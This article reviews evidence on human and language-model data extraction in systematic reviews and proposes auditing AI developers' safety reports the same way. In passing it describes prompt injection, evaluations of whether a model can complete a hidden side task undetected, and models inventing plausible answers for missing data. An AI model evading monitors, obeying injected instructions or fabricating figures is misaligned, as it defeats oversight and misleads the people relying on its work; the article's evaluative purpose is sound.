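# Checking language-model data extraction against two human coders, and using the same method to audit AI developers' safety reports

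## Data extraction, double coding and AI safety reports: the background

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on one question, such as whether a drug relieves anxiety, and determine what those studies show together. They work from documents, mostly journal articles, rather than running their own trials, so their conclusions depend on the facts they copy from those documents. Reviewers call this step data extraction. In *Collecting data*, a chapter of the health-evidence organization Cochrane's handbook for review authors, Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) define data as any information about a study, including its methods, participants, results and investigators.

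Reviewers extract data using a form. Each entry on the form is a data item, which is one piece of information that the person reading the article has to find and write down. That person is the coder, whom reviewers call an "extractor". Here are five items from an invented trial of an anxiety drug.

| Data item | Answer | Where in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people randomized to each group | Drug 60, placebo 60 | Methods, first paragraph |
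| Does the article report masking of participants? | Yes ("identical capsules") | Methods, third paragraph |
| Outcome scale | Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale, 0 to 56, higher is worse | Methods, fifth paragraph |
| Mean score (standard deviation) at week 8 | Drug 14.2 (6.1), placebo 17.0 (6.4) | Results table |
| Source of funding | Not reported | Whole article searched |

A real form is much longer, though Li and colleagues warn that an overambitious one can end up longer than the article. The table follows several of their rules. The coder leaves no cell blank, so the form needs answers such as "not reported" and "cannot tell". The masking question (did participants know which treatment they were getting?) is about what the article reports, because that may not fully reflect how the investigators ran the trial. When an answer takes some judgment, the coder copies the words it was based on.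 "Not reported" means only that the article doesn't give the information. If an article doesn't mention side effects, Li and colleagues think it safest to assume that the authors left them out, not that nobody had any.

The form comes with a codebook, the written rules that define each data item, its permitted answers and how to decide borderline cases. For example, two sensible readers could disagree about whether "people randomized" includes someone who withdrew before the first dose, so the codebook needs a rule for it.

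### Extraction in duplicate

People often make mistakes when copying facts out of articles. Li and colleagues cite one study that found extraction errors in 20 of 34 reviews, and another that found substantial errors in at least 7 of 27. Peer reviewers and editors rarely catch such errors, because doing so would require checking the original articles. The usual remedy is double independent extraction, in which two coders fill in the same form for the same document without seeing each other's answers.

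Data extraction starts with a pilot, in which several people try the draft form on at least a few articles. They note confusing instructions and answers missing from the list of options, and check what they extracted against the source. If they have to change the form a lot, they pilot it again on new articles. In training, the coders then agree on matters such as which number to take when the abstract and a table differ. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the training during the project, because coders forget the rules and their habits drift.

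Next the two coders work through the articles separately. Suppose that for the invented trial one of them enters 14.2 as the drug group's mean and the other enters 13.1. Someone compares the two forms, finds the mismatch, and adjudication begins. The coders talk first, since most disagreements turn out to be one person's slip. Here they might find that 13.1 comes from a second table, which leaves out people who stopped taking the drug. Both coders read the article correctly, but the codebook had no rule about which table to use. The team adds one and may have to recheck articles it has already finished. If talking does not settle a disagreement, a third person can decide. The reviewers write to the study's authors about anything still unresolved, and if that fails too, they report the disagreement in the review. Throughout, the team keeps the two original forms with the agreed one so that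 someone can later measure how often the coders agreed.

Cochrane has turned much of this into rules for its own authors. Under standard C46 in Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies*, which is mandatory, at least two people working independently must extract the outcome data from the reports of each study, and the team must define in advance how it will resolve disagreements. C45 has the same wording for study characteristics, such as the design or the participants' ages, but Cochrane rates it only "highly desirable". Both standards exist because two coders make fewer mistakes and one person's biases are less likely to influence which data go into the review. Cochrane is stricter about outcomes because those numbers are used directly in the synthesis and so affect the conclusions.

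Li and colleagues set a slightly different minimum. They want two independent coders for information critical to interpreting the results and for anything that involves subjective interpretation. The second criterion adds a modest number of items for a drug trial, but it could cover most of the extraction form for an AI safety report.

Li and colleagues call the evidence for duplicate extraction indirect. In the most relevant study they cite, two people extracting data independently made fewer errors than one person extracting and a second verifying. This is relevant here because AI-assisted extraction, the popular way to use a language model, resembles the less accurate arrangement. The model extracts the data first, and a person checks its answers against the document.

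### What AI developers publish

A model report is the document a developer publishes about a new AI model and its safety tests. Developers call it a system card or a model card. The name "model card" may come from the paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed "short documents" with test results for different conditions and demographic groups.

AI developers' safety reports have grown longer, though not steadily. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, Anthropic's June 2024 report on Claude 3.5 had 6 pages of assessment, and its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, reached 319 pages by the count of the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable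 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is shorter, at 212 pages. OpenAI publishes its card for GPT-6 Astra as web pages, so a page count means little.

Anthropic's September report is a fair example of what these reports contain. Its safety evaluations take up pages 14 to 138, in five chapters. The first covers the catastrophic risks named in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for deciding how dangerous a model is. For instance, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic also assesses there how much the model speeds up AI research. The next chapter covers tests of hacking skill and of the safeguards against its misuse. A chapter on harmful requests includes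 child safety, self-harm and political bias. Another covers agents, which are models that act on a computer for the user, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. The longest chapter, at 49 pages, is the alignment assessment. It includes an automated audit of the model's behavior, monitoring of its use inside the company, tests of honesty, and tests of whether the model could carry out a hidden side task undetected.

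Even a 212-page report may not contain everything an auditor needs. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2's safety measures as largely the same as those in two earlier cards. A coder who read only the update would enter "not reported" for details that OpenAI had published elsewhere. Systematic reviewers face the same problem when a trial is written up in several articles, and Cochrane advises them to link all reports of the same study and treat the study as the unit of review.

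Reports also change after publication. Two days after issuing the June report, Anthropic corrected figures labeled "Mythos" that should have read "Fable", and changed the effort setting listed for the model's best result on one test from "max" to "high". Coders who downloaded the file on different days could record different settings, each matching their own copy. Cochrane requires checking for errata, and a form for model reports needs at least a field for the version date.

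The reports also come out quickly, with five releases in five months from Anthropic alone. Besides the June and September 1 reports, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next models on November 9. People who follow these documents have responded by reading selectively. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a long commentary on the November report, concentrates on what is new, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* skips parts of the 319-page report.

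A report audit is a structured check of a model report's contents, made from the published text alone. The auditor cannot read selectively, as a commentator can, because the audit needs the same items from every report, including dull items that have not changed since the last one. Two people would each have to read about 125 pages of safety evaluation for every release. A language model can go through the whole document in minutes and fill in the same form each time, so handing it the job is appealing.

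The advice on automation from Li and colleagues dates from 2019 and is too old to help much. At that time, each extraction tool handled between one and seven data items, and most only highlighted sentences that might contain the answer. Li and colleagues did not recommend any tool for routine use. Their suggestion that automated extraction might first serve as a check on human coders, before replacing them, is still relevant, as is their complaint that there was no common dataset for evaluating the tools.

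### Scoring a coder

Researchers test a coder, human or machine, against a reference standard, which is a set of answers they treat as correct. It usually consists of the adjudicated answers of two human coders, and it can still contain errors, since two people can agree on a mistake.

Suppose the form has 100 data items in total across a few reports. By the reference standard, the reports contain the information for 60 of them and lack it for the other 40. A language model fills in the same forms:

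| By the reference standard | Model gives the right answer | Model gives a wrong answer | Model enters "not reported" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information present | 54 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Information absent | – | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Sensitivity is the share of the information present in a document that the coder finds, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Specificity is the share of absent items that the coder correctly records as absent, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of the coder's extracted answers that are correct, here 54 of the model's 72 answers (54 + 2 + 16), or 75%.

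The model supplied answers for 16 items on which the reports had no information, so the first figure alone makes it look better than it is. This matters in a report audit because the gaps are often the main finding. If a developer never stated how many times it ran a test, a coder that fills in a plausible number hides the omission the auditor was looking for.

Positive predictive value also depends on how much the documents contain. If only 20 of the 100 items were present and the model's error rates stayed the same, the model would give about 18 right answers and 33 wrong ones, and the value would drop from 75% to about 36%. A good figure from well-reported clinical trials therefore may not hold for model reports with many omissions.

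All three measures require treating one side as correct. When neither side can be treated that way, as with two human coders before adjudication, researchers measure agreement instead. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two coders, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it allows any number of coders, missing answers and ordered categories such as low, medium and high.

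### Two differences from clinical trials

To apply this procedure to AI safety reports, researchers would replace the trial article with a model report, write a new form and codebook, and have two people and a language model fill in the form. Two obstacles make this harder than it looks.

The items to extract from safety reports are less clearly defined than those in trial reports. Trial researchers broadly agree on what a sample size is, but "Which model did the developer test?" can have several answers within one safety report. Anthropic's September report covers two configurations of one model, Fable 5.1 with extra safeguards and Mythos 5.1 with fewer, and some tests used a "helpful-only" variant with no safeguards, so the coder has to answer the question separately for each test.

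Results can be harder to code. In one test of whether the model could run a covert influence campaign, the helpful-only variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. But Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared saturated (too easy to measure further gains) and used simulated people as targets. If the data item is "Did the model reach the threshold?", one careful coder might enter "yes" and another "cannot tell". Mowshowitz agrees with several of the verdicts in these reports, but complains that borderline risk ratings are "a function of vibes" and asks what score would have triggered the next biological threshold. This is a practical problem for someone writing a codebook, who can't give coders a rule for applying a criterion that the developer has not stated. Reporting standards such as STREAM are meant to get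 developers to state more of their criteria.

The other difference is independence. Systematic reviewers are used to self-interested authors, because drug companies also write up their own trials. But reviewers can often check a trials register, or a review by a regulator whose staff reanalyzed the original data, and they don't need the drug company's help to read. Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations in-house, although outside testers contributed. It published its assessment of catastrophic risks, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), with redactions, so it also controls part of what outsiders can read. Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment in both documents. An outside auditor can also end up relying on the company's model without meaning to. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 as the most capable public model at its release, by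 a healthy margin, so anyone who wanted the strongest available model to read Anthropic's September report would have been using the model that the report was about.

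## How accurate people and language models are at extraction in systematic reviews

An auditor who uses a language model to extract data from a safety report has to decide how accurate the model must be, and the obvious standard is how accurately people do the same kind of work. Systematic reviewers have been counting their own extraction errors for about twenty years and have found many.

### Errors in published reviews

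The two error counts from Cochrane's handbook chapter, 7 of 27 reviews and 20 of 34, come from researchers who rechecked the data. The 7 of 27 is from a 2007 study by Gøtzsche and colleagues. According to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), Gøtzsche's team randomly chose two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses (calculations that pool several trials into one estimate). Two people independently extracted the data again. The team then calculated the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and counted an error if it differed from the published value by more than 0.1.

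The invented anxiety trial shows how strict this test is. The gap between its group means is 2.8 points and its standard deviation is about 6.25, so the standardized mean difference is 0.45. A coder who entered 13.1 for the drug group's mean instead of 14.2 would get 0.62, which the test counts as an error. In 17 of the 27 meta-analyses, at least one of the two trials had such an error. The team then examined ten meta-analyses that contained a faulty trial, and in seven of them the pooled estimate was also off by more than 0.1.

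Jones and colleagues reported in 2005 that a statistician who checked the data in one Cochrane group's reviews found errors in 20 of 34. *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the same figure, as 59%, but Mathes and colleagues give it as half. The two teams may have divided by different totals, since Mathes and colleagues mention 42 reviews in one place and 34 in another. About 23% of the errors the statistician found were misinterpretations, such as mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation. Jones and colleagues wrote that every error changed a summary result but that none changed a review's conclusions.

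That reassurance is weaker for side effects, which are often so rare that one miscounted patient matters. If two people died in one group of a trial and one in the other, a coder who records one death instead of two cuts the relative risk from two to one. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce the numbers for 10,386 trials in 201 reviews of side effects, using the articles, a trials register and drug companies' websites, but could not do so for 17.0% of the trials. Because each review covers many trials, 66.8% of the 829 meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews contained at least one error. When they recalculated 288 of the meta-analyses with corrected data, the effect changed direction in 10 of them, and 19 gained or lost statistical significance.

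About half of the errors were wrong numbers. One meta-analysis reported heart failure in 482 patients in a trial group where 68 had it; 482 was the number who had stopped treatment because of side effects. Another 30% were what Xu and colleagues call ambiguous errors, where the reviewers had not defined the outcome clearly and nobody could work out where their number came from. Some reviewers also entered zero events when the outcome was missing from the trial report, an assumption Cochrane warns against in its handbook chapter. Ambiguous errors are the biggest concern for AI safety reports, because the items there are harder to define.

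These problems occurred even though 83% of the 201 reviews stated that two people had extracted the data.

### How much a second coder helps

The handbook chapter's main evidence for double independent extraction is *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, a small study by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues that used 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. For each trial, one pair of reviewers extracted the data independently and settled their differences. In a second pair, one person extracted the data and the other verified it. The reviewers took turns in these roles and did not know the hypothesis. The researchers then compared both pairs' data with a reference data set, which one reviewer had extracted and an experienced statistician had verified.

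Extraction with verification produced 21.7% more errors than double extraction, though the absolute difference is small. Consistent with this, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, quote human error rates of 17.7% for single extraction and 14.5% for double, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. Double extraction took 49 minutes longer on average, according to Mathes and colleagues, and neither method shifted the pooled estimates significantly away from the reference.

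A larger experiment found even less of an advantage for independent extraction. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) covers 26 pairs of coders. Each pair worked through six articles, two by each of three methods. Independent extraction with adjudication gave errors in 15% of items, compared with 16% when one person extracted the data and the other verified it. The error rate was 17% when pairs verified with the Data Abstraction Assistant, software that links each answer to its place in the article. The forms had a median of 121 items per study. In *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues report that independent extraction took 142 minutes per study, against about 90 for the other methods, and suggest that reviewers reconsider using it. The published article is more cautious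 and concludes that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex items.

Two independent coders did better than a coder and a verifier by about three percentage points in one study and one point in the other. With either method, roughly 15% of the answers were still wrong or missing.

More experience does not help much either. Mathes and colleagues summarize a study by Horton and colleagues in which the median error rate was about 25% whether the coders had minimal, moderate or substantial experience. Experience made some difference in a study by Tendal and colleagues, in which different people extracted data from the same 45 trials. By the 0.1 criterion, experienced methodologists agreed with one another on 61% of the trials and PhD students on 46%.

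*Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest error rates. The researchers recruited 100 people through universities and hospitals that teach evidence-based medicine and had them extract only counts of side effects. The error rate was 65% for drug trials and 60% for trials of other treatments before cross-checking, and 45% and 40% afterwards. These rates are per trial rather than per number, so they are not comparable with the 15% in the software trial. Tang and colleagues found the improvement disappointing enough to suggest a third extractor.

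Published reviews usually describe how the coders extracted data but almost never include a measurement of how well they did it. *Reporting of methods to prepare, pilot and perform data extraction* (Büchter, Weise and Pieper, 2021) examined 152 reviews from 2020. Of these, 88% reported how data were extracted and 70% how disagreements were resolved. Only 16% mentioned a pilot, 7% published the extraction form, and none reported whether the coders had been trained. Independent extraction by at least two people was much more common in Cochrane reviews (89%) than in others (61%). Of the 145 reviews that had any studies to extract, only five reported that disagreements had occurred.

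### Claude with a human checker against people alone

Because people make so many mistakes, a model's score is hard to interpret without a score for people on the same documents. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports both. The study took place within six ongoing systematic reviews, so the coders worked under ordinary conditions, and it covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items. It compared extraction by Anthropic's Claude, with a person verifying the answers, to extraction done entirely by people. The project used three successive versions of the model (Claude 2.1, Claude 3.0 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

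| | AI-assisted | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted arm also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though Gartlehner and colleagues say they had trouble tracking time consistently.

The two-point lead in accuracy is probably too small to rely on. The published confidence intervals, 90.4% to 91.6% and 88.3% to 89.6%, do not overlap, but they are what one gets by treating all 9,341 items as independent. Errors tend to cluster, because a confusing article or a careless coder produces several at once, so the real uncertainty is larger. The major error rates are practically the same. Claude with a human checker seems to have done about as well as people alone, in less time.

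Omissions were the most common error in both arms. They lower sensitivity but don't affect positive predictive value, which is why the latter can be close to 99% when 9% or 11% of the items were wrong. Omissions may also be harder for a checker to catch than wrong answers, because the checker has to search the article again instead of quickly comparing an answer with the passage it came from. In an audit, an omission of this kind would make it look as if the developer hadn't reported the information.

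### Why the two arms agreed on only 77% of items

Concordance, the share of items on which the two arms gave matching answers, was 77.2%. This is lower than either arm's accuracy, which can happen when the arms make mistakes on different items. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the AI-assisted arm got 9 wrong and the human arm got 11 wrong. The arms would differ on only two items if they shared as many mistakes as possible, but on 20 if they never got the same item wrong. Concordance would then be 80%, although each arm was right on about 90% of items.

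The two arms disagreed on 22.8% of items, but errors can account for disagreement on at most 20%. Unless the percentages are based on different sets of items, there must have been about 260 items on which the two answers differed and both were counted as correct. This could easily happen with descriptive items. For example, one coder might write "adults with insomnia" and another "outpatients aged 18 to 65 with chronic insomnia", and neither would be wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that assessing concordance took subjective judgment.

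This result suggests that a model could be useful as a second coder, because if people and models make mistakes on different items, comparing their answers will expose most of the errors. How reliable the result is depends on how the researchers made the reference standard. The adjudicators did not know which arm an answer came from. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls the standard "enhanced human data extraction", which suggests that it started from the human answers and improved on them.

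*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol for a very similar comparison, describes one such procedure in detail. A senior reviewer will compare the two finished spreadsheets without knowing which is which. Where they differ, the reviewer will read the article and record the right answer, which becomes the reference standard. Nobody will check the entries that match, which saves a great deal of work but means that a mistake made in both arms will go undetected. If Gartlehner and colleagues did the same, their two arms would appear to share no mistakes, however many they actually shared.

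The protocol also has an unusual scoring rule. If the article reports an item and the coder enters a wrong value, that counts as a false negative, just as if the coder had missed the item. Only answers to items that the article does not report count as false positives. A coder could therefore enter many wrong numbers and still have a positive predictive value near 100%. Anyone comparing such percentages across studies needs to check how each study defines them.

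### ChatGPT as the second coder

Gartlehner and colleagues tested Claude and a human checker as a team, so their 91.0% does not show how well Claude would do alone. Jensen and colleagues tested whether a model's unedited answers were good enough to replace one of two human coders. Two of the researchers, working separately on different accounts, each asked ChatGPT-4o, OpenAI's May 2024 model, 22 questions about each of 11 articles on exercise and falls, which gave 484 answers. The reference standard was the extraction that two people had agreed on for a review in progress.

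The team decided in advance that the model would qualify as a second reviewer if at least 80% of its answers were right and fewer than 10% were false. It got 92.4% right and 5.2% false, and took 3.5 hours, compared with 25 to 30 for people. Jensen and colleagues compared the 5.2% with the human error rates of 17.7% and 14.5%, but these figures are not directly comparable because the 5.2% excludes incomplete and missing answers. An answer could also count as right despite containing additional false information, as long as it dealt correctly with the question. The two researchers who entered the questions also graded the answers.

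A more basic limit is that the team did not test the arrangement recommended in the study's title. To do so, they would have had to pair ChatGPT's answers with one person's, adjudicate the differences, and compare the result with what two people produce. The study does show that the model's answers were good enough to make the arrangement worth trying.

### Models on their own

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, tested how well language models extract data without human help. They collected the 58 trials included in six published meta-analyses on hypertension, diabetes and orthopedics and gave the full articles to Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini. For the reference standard, they extracted the data directly from the trial articles instead of copying it from the meta-analyses. Two trained staff members checked this data, and medical experts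 advised on the choice of variables.

All three models had high precision (positive predictive value) but poor recall (sensitivity), because they left out a lot of data. The AI-assisted arm of Gartlehner's study showed the same pattern, but here no one added the missing data.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak tried three remedies. They had each model review and revise its own answers. They merged the answers of all three models, using the majority answer where two agreed. And they replaced the general instructions with prompts written for each meta-analysis, which named the outcomes to look for, such as bone density at the hip and lower spine. The tailored prompts worked best, raising recall by up to 15%. Some of what looked like careless reading evidently came from vague instructions. This is encouraging because an auditor has full control over the instructions.

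The weakest results for a model alone come from the UK Health Security Agency. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around LLaMa 3-70B, which could run on the agency's own computers. Public health research is more varied than drug research, and the 24 articles included surveys, interviews and computer simulations as well as trials. Two reviewers compared 173 extracted answers with those from an earlier human review. They rated 42% fully accurate and 68% acceptable, meaning that any error was one a human coder might reasonably make, and found major errors in 21%.

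The system's design explains some of this. It split each article into pieces, searched for those most relevant to a question, and passed only those to the model. If the search picked the wrong piece, the model could not answer correctly.

### Asking the same question again

A person who extracts data from the same article twice may give different answers, and so may a model. Simmons and colleagues asked their system each question ten times in a row, with the setting that controls randomness close to zero. On average, the largest group of identical answers for each item contained 7.1 of the ten.

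This test is strict, because a change of wording is enough to make two answers count as different. Jensen and colleagues used a lenient test that compared the grade each answer received, so two different false answers would count as agreement. By that test, their two ChatGPT sessions agreed 94.1% of the time. The sessions agreed 98.2% of the time when the article contained the information but 77.2% when it did not, and the chance-corrected measure fell from 0.98 to 0.43. Many of ChatGPT's false answers were plausible inventions where the right response was that the article did not give the information. This happened even though the researchers had tried to prevent it by first asking whether the study had collected the data at all.

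In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) had models extract data in three sessions over several weeks. For background items, such as study design and patients' characteristics, the answers matched across sessions in 76% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. For outcomes such as deaths, they matched in only 45% to 66%. An auditor could run every question more than once and send items with inconsistent answers to a person, though this would not catch a model that makes the same mistake every time.

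### Which items go well and which go badly

| Kind of item | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Study objective | 92% acceptable | Simmons and colleagues |
| Setting | 92% acceptable | Simmons and colleagues |
| Study design | 90% acceptable | Simmons and colleagues |
| Participants | 67% acceptable | Simmons and colleagues |
| Time period | 54% acceptable | Simmons and colleagues |
| Outcomes | 50% acceptable | Simmons and colleagues |
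| Public health measure under test | 46% acceptable | Simmons and colleagues |
| Background items | 82% to 92% without error | Oami and colleagues |
| Outcome data | 28% to 81% without error | Oami and colleagues |

Models do well on facts that authors state once and in standard terms, usually near the beginning of an article. They do badly on outcomes, which reviewers need most and for which Cochrane requires two people to extract the data.

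Oami and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 36 studies whose data had already been extracted by hand for a Japanese sepsis guideline. Claude did best on both kinds of item. Gemini scored 28% on outcomes, mostly because it left information out, but its score rose to 63% when the researchers told it to find problems in its previous answer and improve it. Other changes to the prompt made little difference. The models rarely invented answers.

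Part of the gap in that study comes from the grading. A background item counted as error-free if about 80% of the information was right, but this allowance didn't apply to outcome numbers. In 13% to 24% of cases, depending on the model, the two human graders still disagreed about whether an outcome was wrong.

The low scores in the public health study arose partly because the model and the human coders were working from different codebooks. For outcomes, the model was asked "What were the outcomes this study monitored?", but the human coders had recorded only the outcomes relevant to their own review. For the time period, the model was asked for a duration, with "10 weeks" as an example, but the human coders had written down dates. A new research assistant given only these questions would also have lost marks. Simmons and colleagues scored these mismatches as errors by the model, and some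 surely were. The risk of mismatched codebooks is higher with AI safety reports, for which no established codebook exists.

### Models alongside a panel of experts

Most of these items have a right answer in the article, but others call for an opinion, such as whether a study's methods were sound. Researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg tested models on both kinds in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). They used 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumors in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts from a pool of seven answered the specialist questions about each paper, as did GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

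The researchers added each model to the panel of experts as a fourth member and checked whether agreement within the panel fell, rather than scoring the models against a single correct answer. Adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano did not change agreement significantly. The Gemini models were consistent with the panel on most tasks, but they were more lenient than the experts in deciding that a paper met the criteria for a microbe causing cancer.

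Matching the experts is a fairly low standard here, because the experts did not agree very well with each other. Krippendorff's alpha among them was 0.34 on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers set that measure aside and devised their own, partly because at least two of the three experts had given the same answer 92% of the time. But at least two of three people always agree on a yes-or-no question, so the 92% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. With only 24 papers, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that there was none.

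The models' most persistent weaknesses were judging methods and spotting contradictions within a paper. The study can't show whether people do better, because a single trainee supplied the human answers to these questions, though the team discussed the contradictions afterwards. An auditor would ask similar questions about a safety report, such as whether a claim in the summary matches the results 80 pages later.

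### Old models and current guidance

Validation studies come out much more slowly than models. Oami and colleagues ran their extractions in May and June 2024, finished grading them in January 2026 and published in April 2026. By then developers had long since replaced all three models. The newest answers in any of these studies are the Johannesburg team's from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which it began collecting in November 2025. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, published in June 2026, is a plan to test Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in children. The plan also includes repeating some extractions after a week and after a month, and testing whether the model can correct its own errors. None of these studies covers the models that an auditor would use at the end of 2026.

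Newer models likely miss less and read tables better, so the scores from 2024 probably understate what is now possible. Before language models, automated extraction from full texts was 69% to 90% accurate, according to training slides from Cochrane, and the tools typically needed large sets of labeled examples. But even with a better model, errors caused by the codebook, such as a question about duration when the auditor wants dates, will remain until someone fixes it.

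The June 2026 protocol describes a joint position statement on AI from Cochrane and three other bodies that set standards for evidence reviews: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the statement, researchers are responsible for their final output and should report their use of AI openly. More detailed guidance, called RAISE (Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), exists in draft. According to the protocol, most research so far has paired a model with a human checker because human oversight is still considered essential.

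Cochrane's rule that two people extract outcome data independently also still applies. A model plus one checker does not meet it, since there is only one person, and the checker sees the model's answer from the start. A team that wanted to use a model and keep that independence would have the person fill in the form before seeing the model's answers, which would use up much of the 41 minutes.

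## Deciding what to extract from a safety report

Earlier reviewers have already done much of the work of writing data extraction forms for clinical trials. Sample size is one of the easiest items to extract. It is a whole number, nearly every trial article reports it, and one codebook rule about early withdrawals settles most of the unclear cases. If one coder enters 120 and the other 118, they can usually find the reason for the difference.

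A typical question about an AI safety test is whether the developer describes the elicitation "in sufficient detail". Elicitation means everything testers do to get a model to perform at its best, such as how they word the questions, how many attempts they allow and whether the model can search the web. This matters because a low score can result from poor elicitation as well as from a weak model. If the developer mentions only "custom prompts and search tools", one coder may accept that as sufficient while the other wants to see a prompt. Both have read the sentence correctly, and nothing else in the report will resolve their disagreement.

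### Facts, judgments and inferences

Some items an auditor might extract are stated facts, such as sample size. Others are judgments, such as whether a description is detailed enough. An auditor may also want to infer what a result means, for example whether a score shows that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

One model report can raise all three kinds of question. According to the commentary *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Google DeepMind concluded that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not dangerous in this respect because it "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The company published scores on six multiple-choice tests, but it gave no human scores for comparison and did not say what would have changed its conclusion.

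| Question about the Gemini 2.5 Pro report | Kind of item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer state a conclusion about weapons? | Stated fact | Yes |
| Does the developer state what result would have changed it? | Stated fact | No |
| Is the reasoning clear enough for an outsider to check? | Judgment of adequacy | Depends on what "clear enough" means |
| Do the six scores support the conclusion? | Inference | Needs a biosecurity expert and facts from outside the report |

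A reader can learn a good deal from the two factual answers alone, and a coder can get them right or wrong. A coder who answers the last question is redoing the developer's risk assessment with less information than the developer had, which isn't really extraction.

Published reviews of safety reports contain many judgments of adequacy. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies, reviewers credit Anthropic with "strong elicitation" and OpenAI with a "comparatively broad risk assessment". Such judgments can be useful when experts make them, but two coders could not record "strong" consistently without a rule for what counts as strong. An earlier table from the institute, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), contains a better example of an item to extract. It records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude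 Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

Vague terms cause trouble even when the question looks factual. For *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues started without a form and collected every safety claim they could find in OpenAI's report on GPT-5. Two annotators and a third expert spent about ten hours in meetings over three weeks and ended up with 74 claims, which they traced to 22 unstated requirements. They also had to write a glossary. OpenAI's report defined "deception", but the team had to write its own definition of "safeguard" and took one for "sycophancy" from Wikipedia. The glossary marks each definition as the developer's or the team's own, a practice that any codebook for model reports could copy.

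### The STREAM standard

For tests of chemical and biological danger, an auditor can start from the 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for how developers should report these tests. The criteria are grouped into six categories and apply to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method.

| Category | Criteria | Example of what the report should contain |
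|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | A sample question and answer from the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version tested |
| Model performance | 3 | A margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, if the developer compares the model with people |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What results would have changed the conclusion |

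No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only if people grade the answers, three others apply only if a model does, and the baseline criteria depend on whether the developer used a human comparison.

Each criterion has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part. For example, in the criterion on the number of questions, the minimum is how many the model answered. If the testers used only some of the questions from a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original test and how they chose the questions. A report scores 1 point on a criterion if it contains the whole minimum and "all or most" of the full-credit information, half a point if it contains only the minimum, and zero otherwise.

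McCaslin and colleagues wanted independent reviewers to reach similar grades in most cases. Three of them drafted versions separately and merged them, and 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies commented. Five people then used a near-final draft to score two real model reports. The team clarified the wording afterward but gives no figure for how closely the five agreed.

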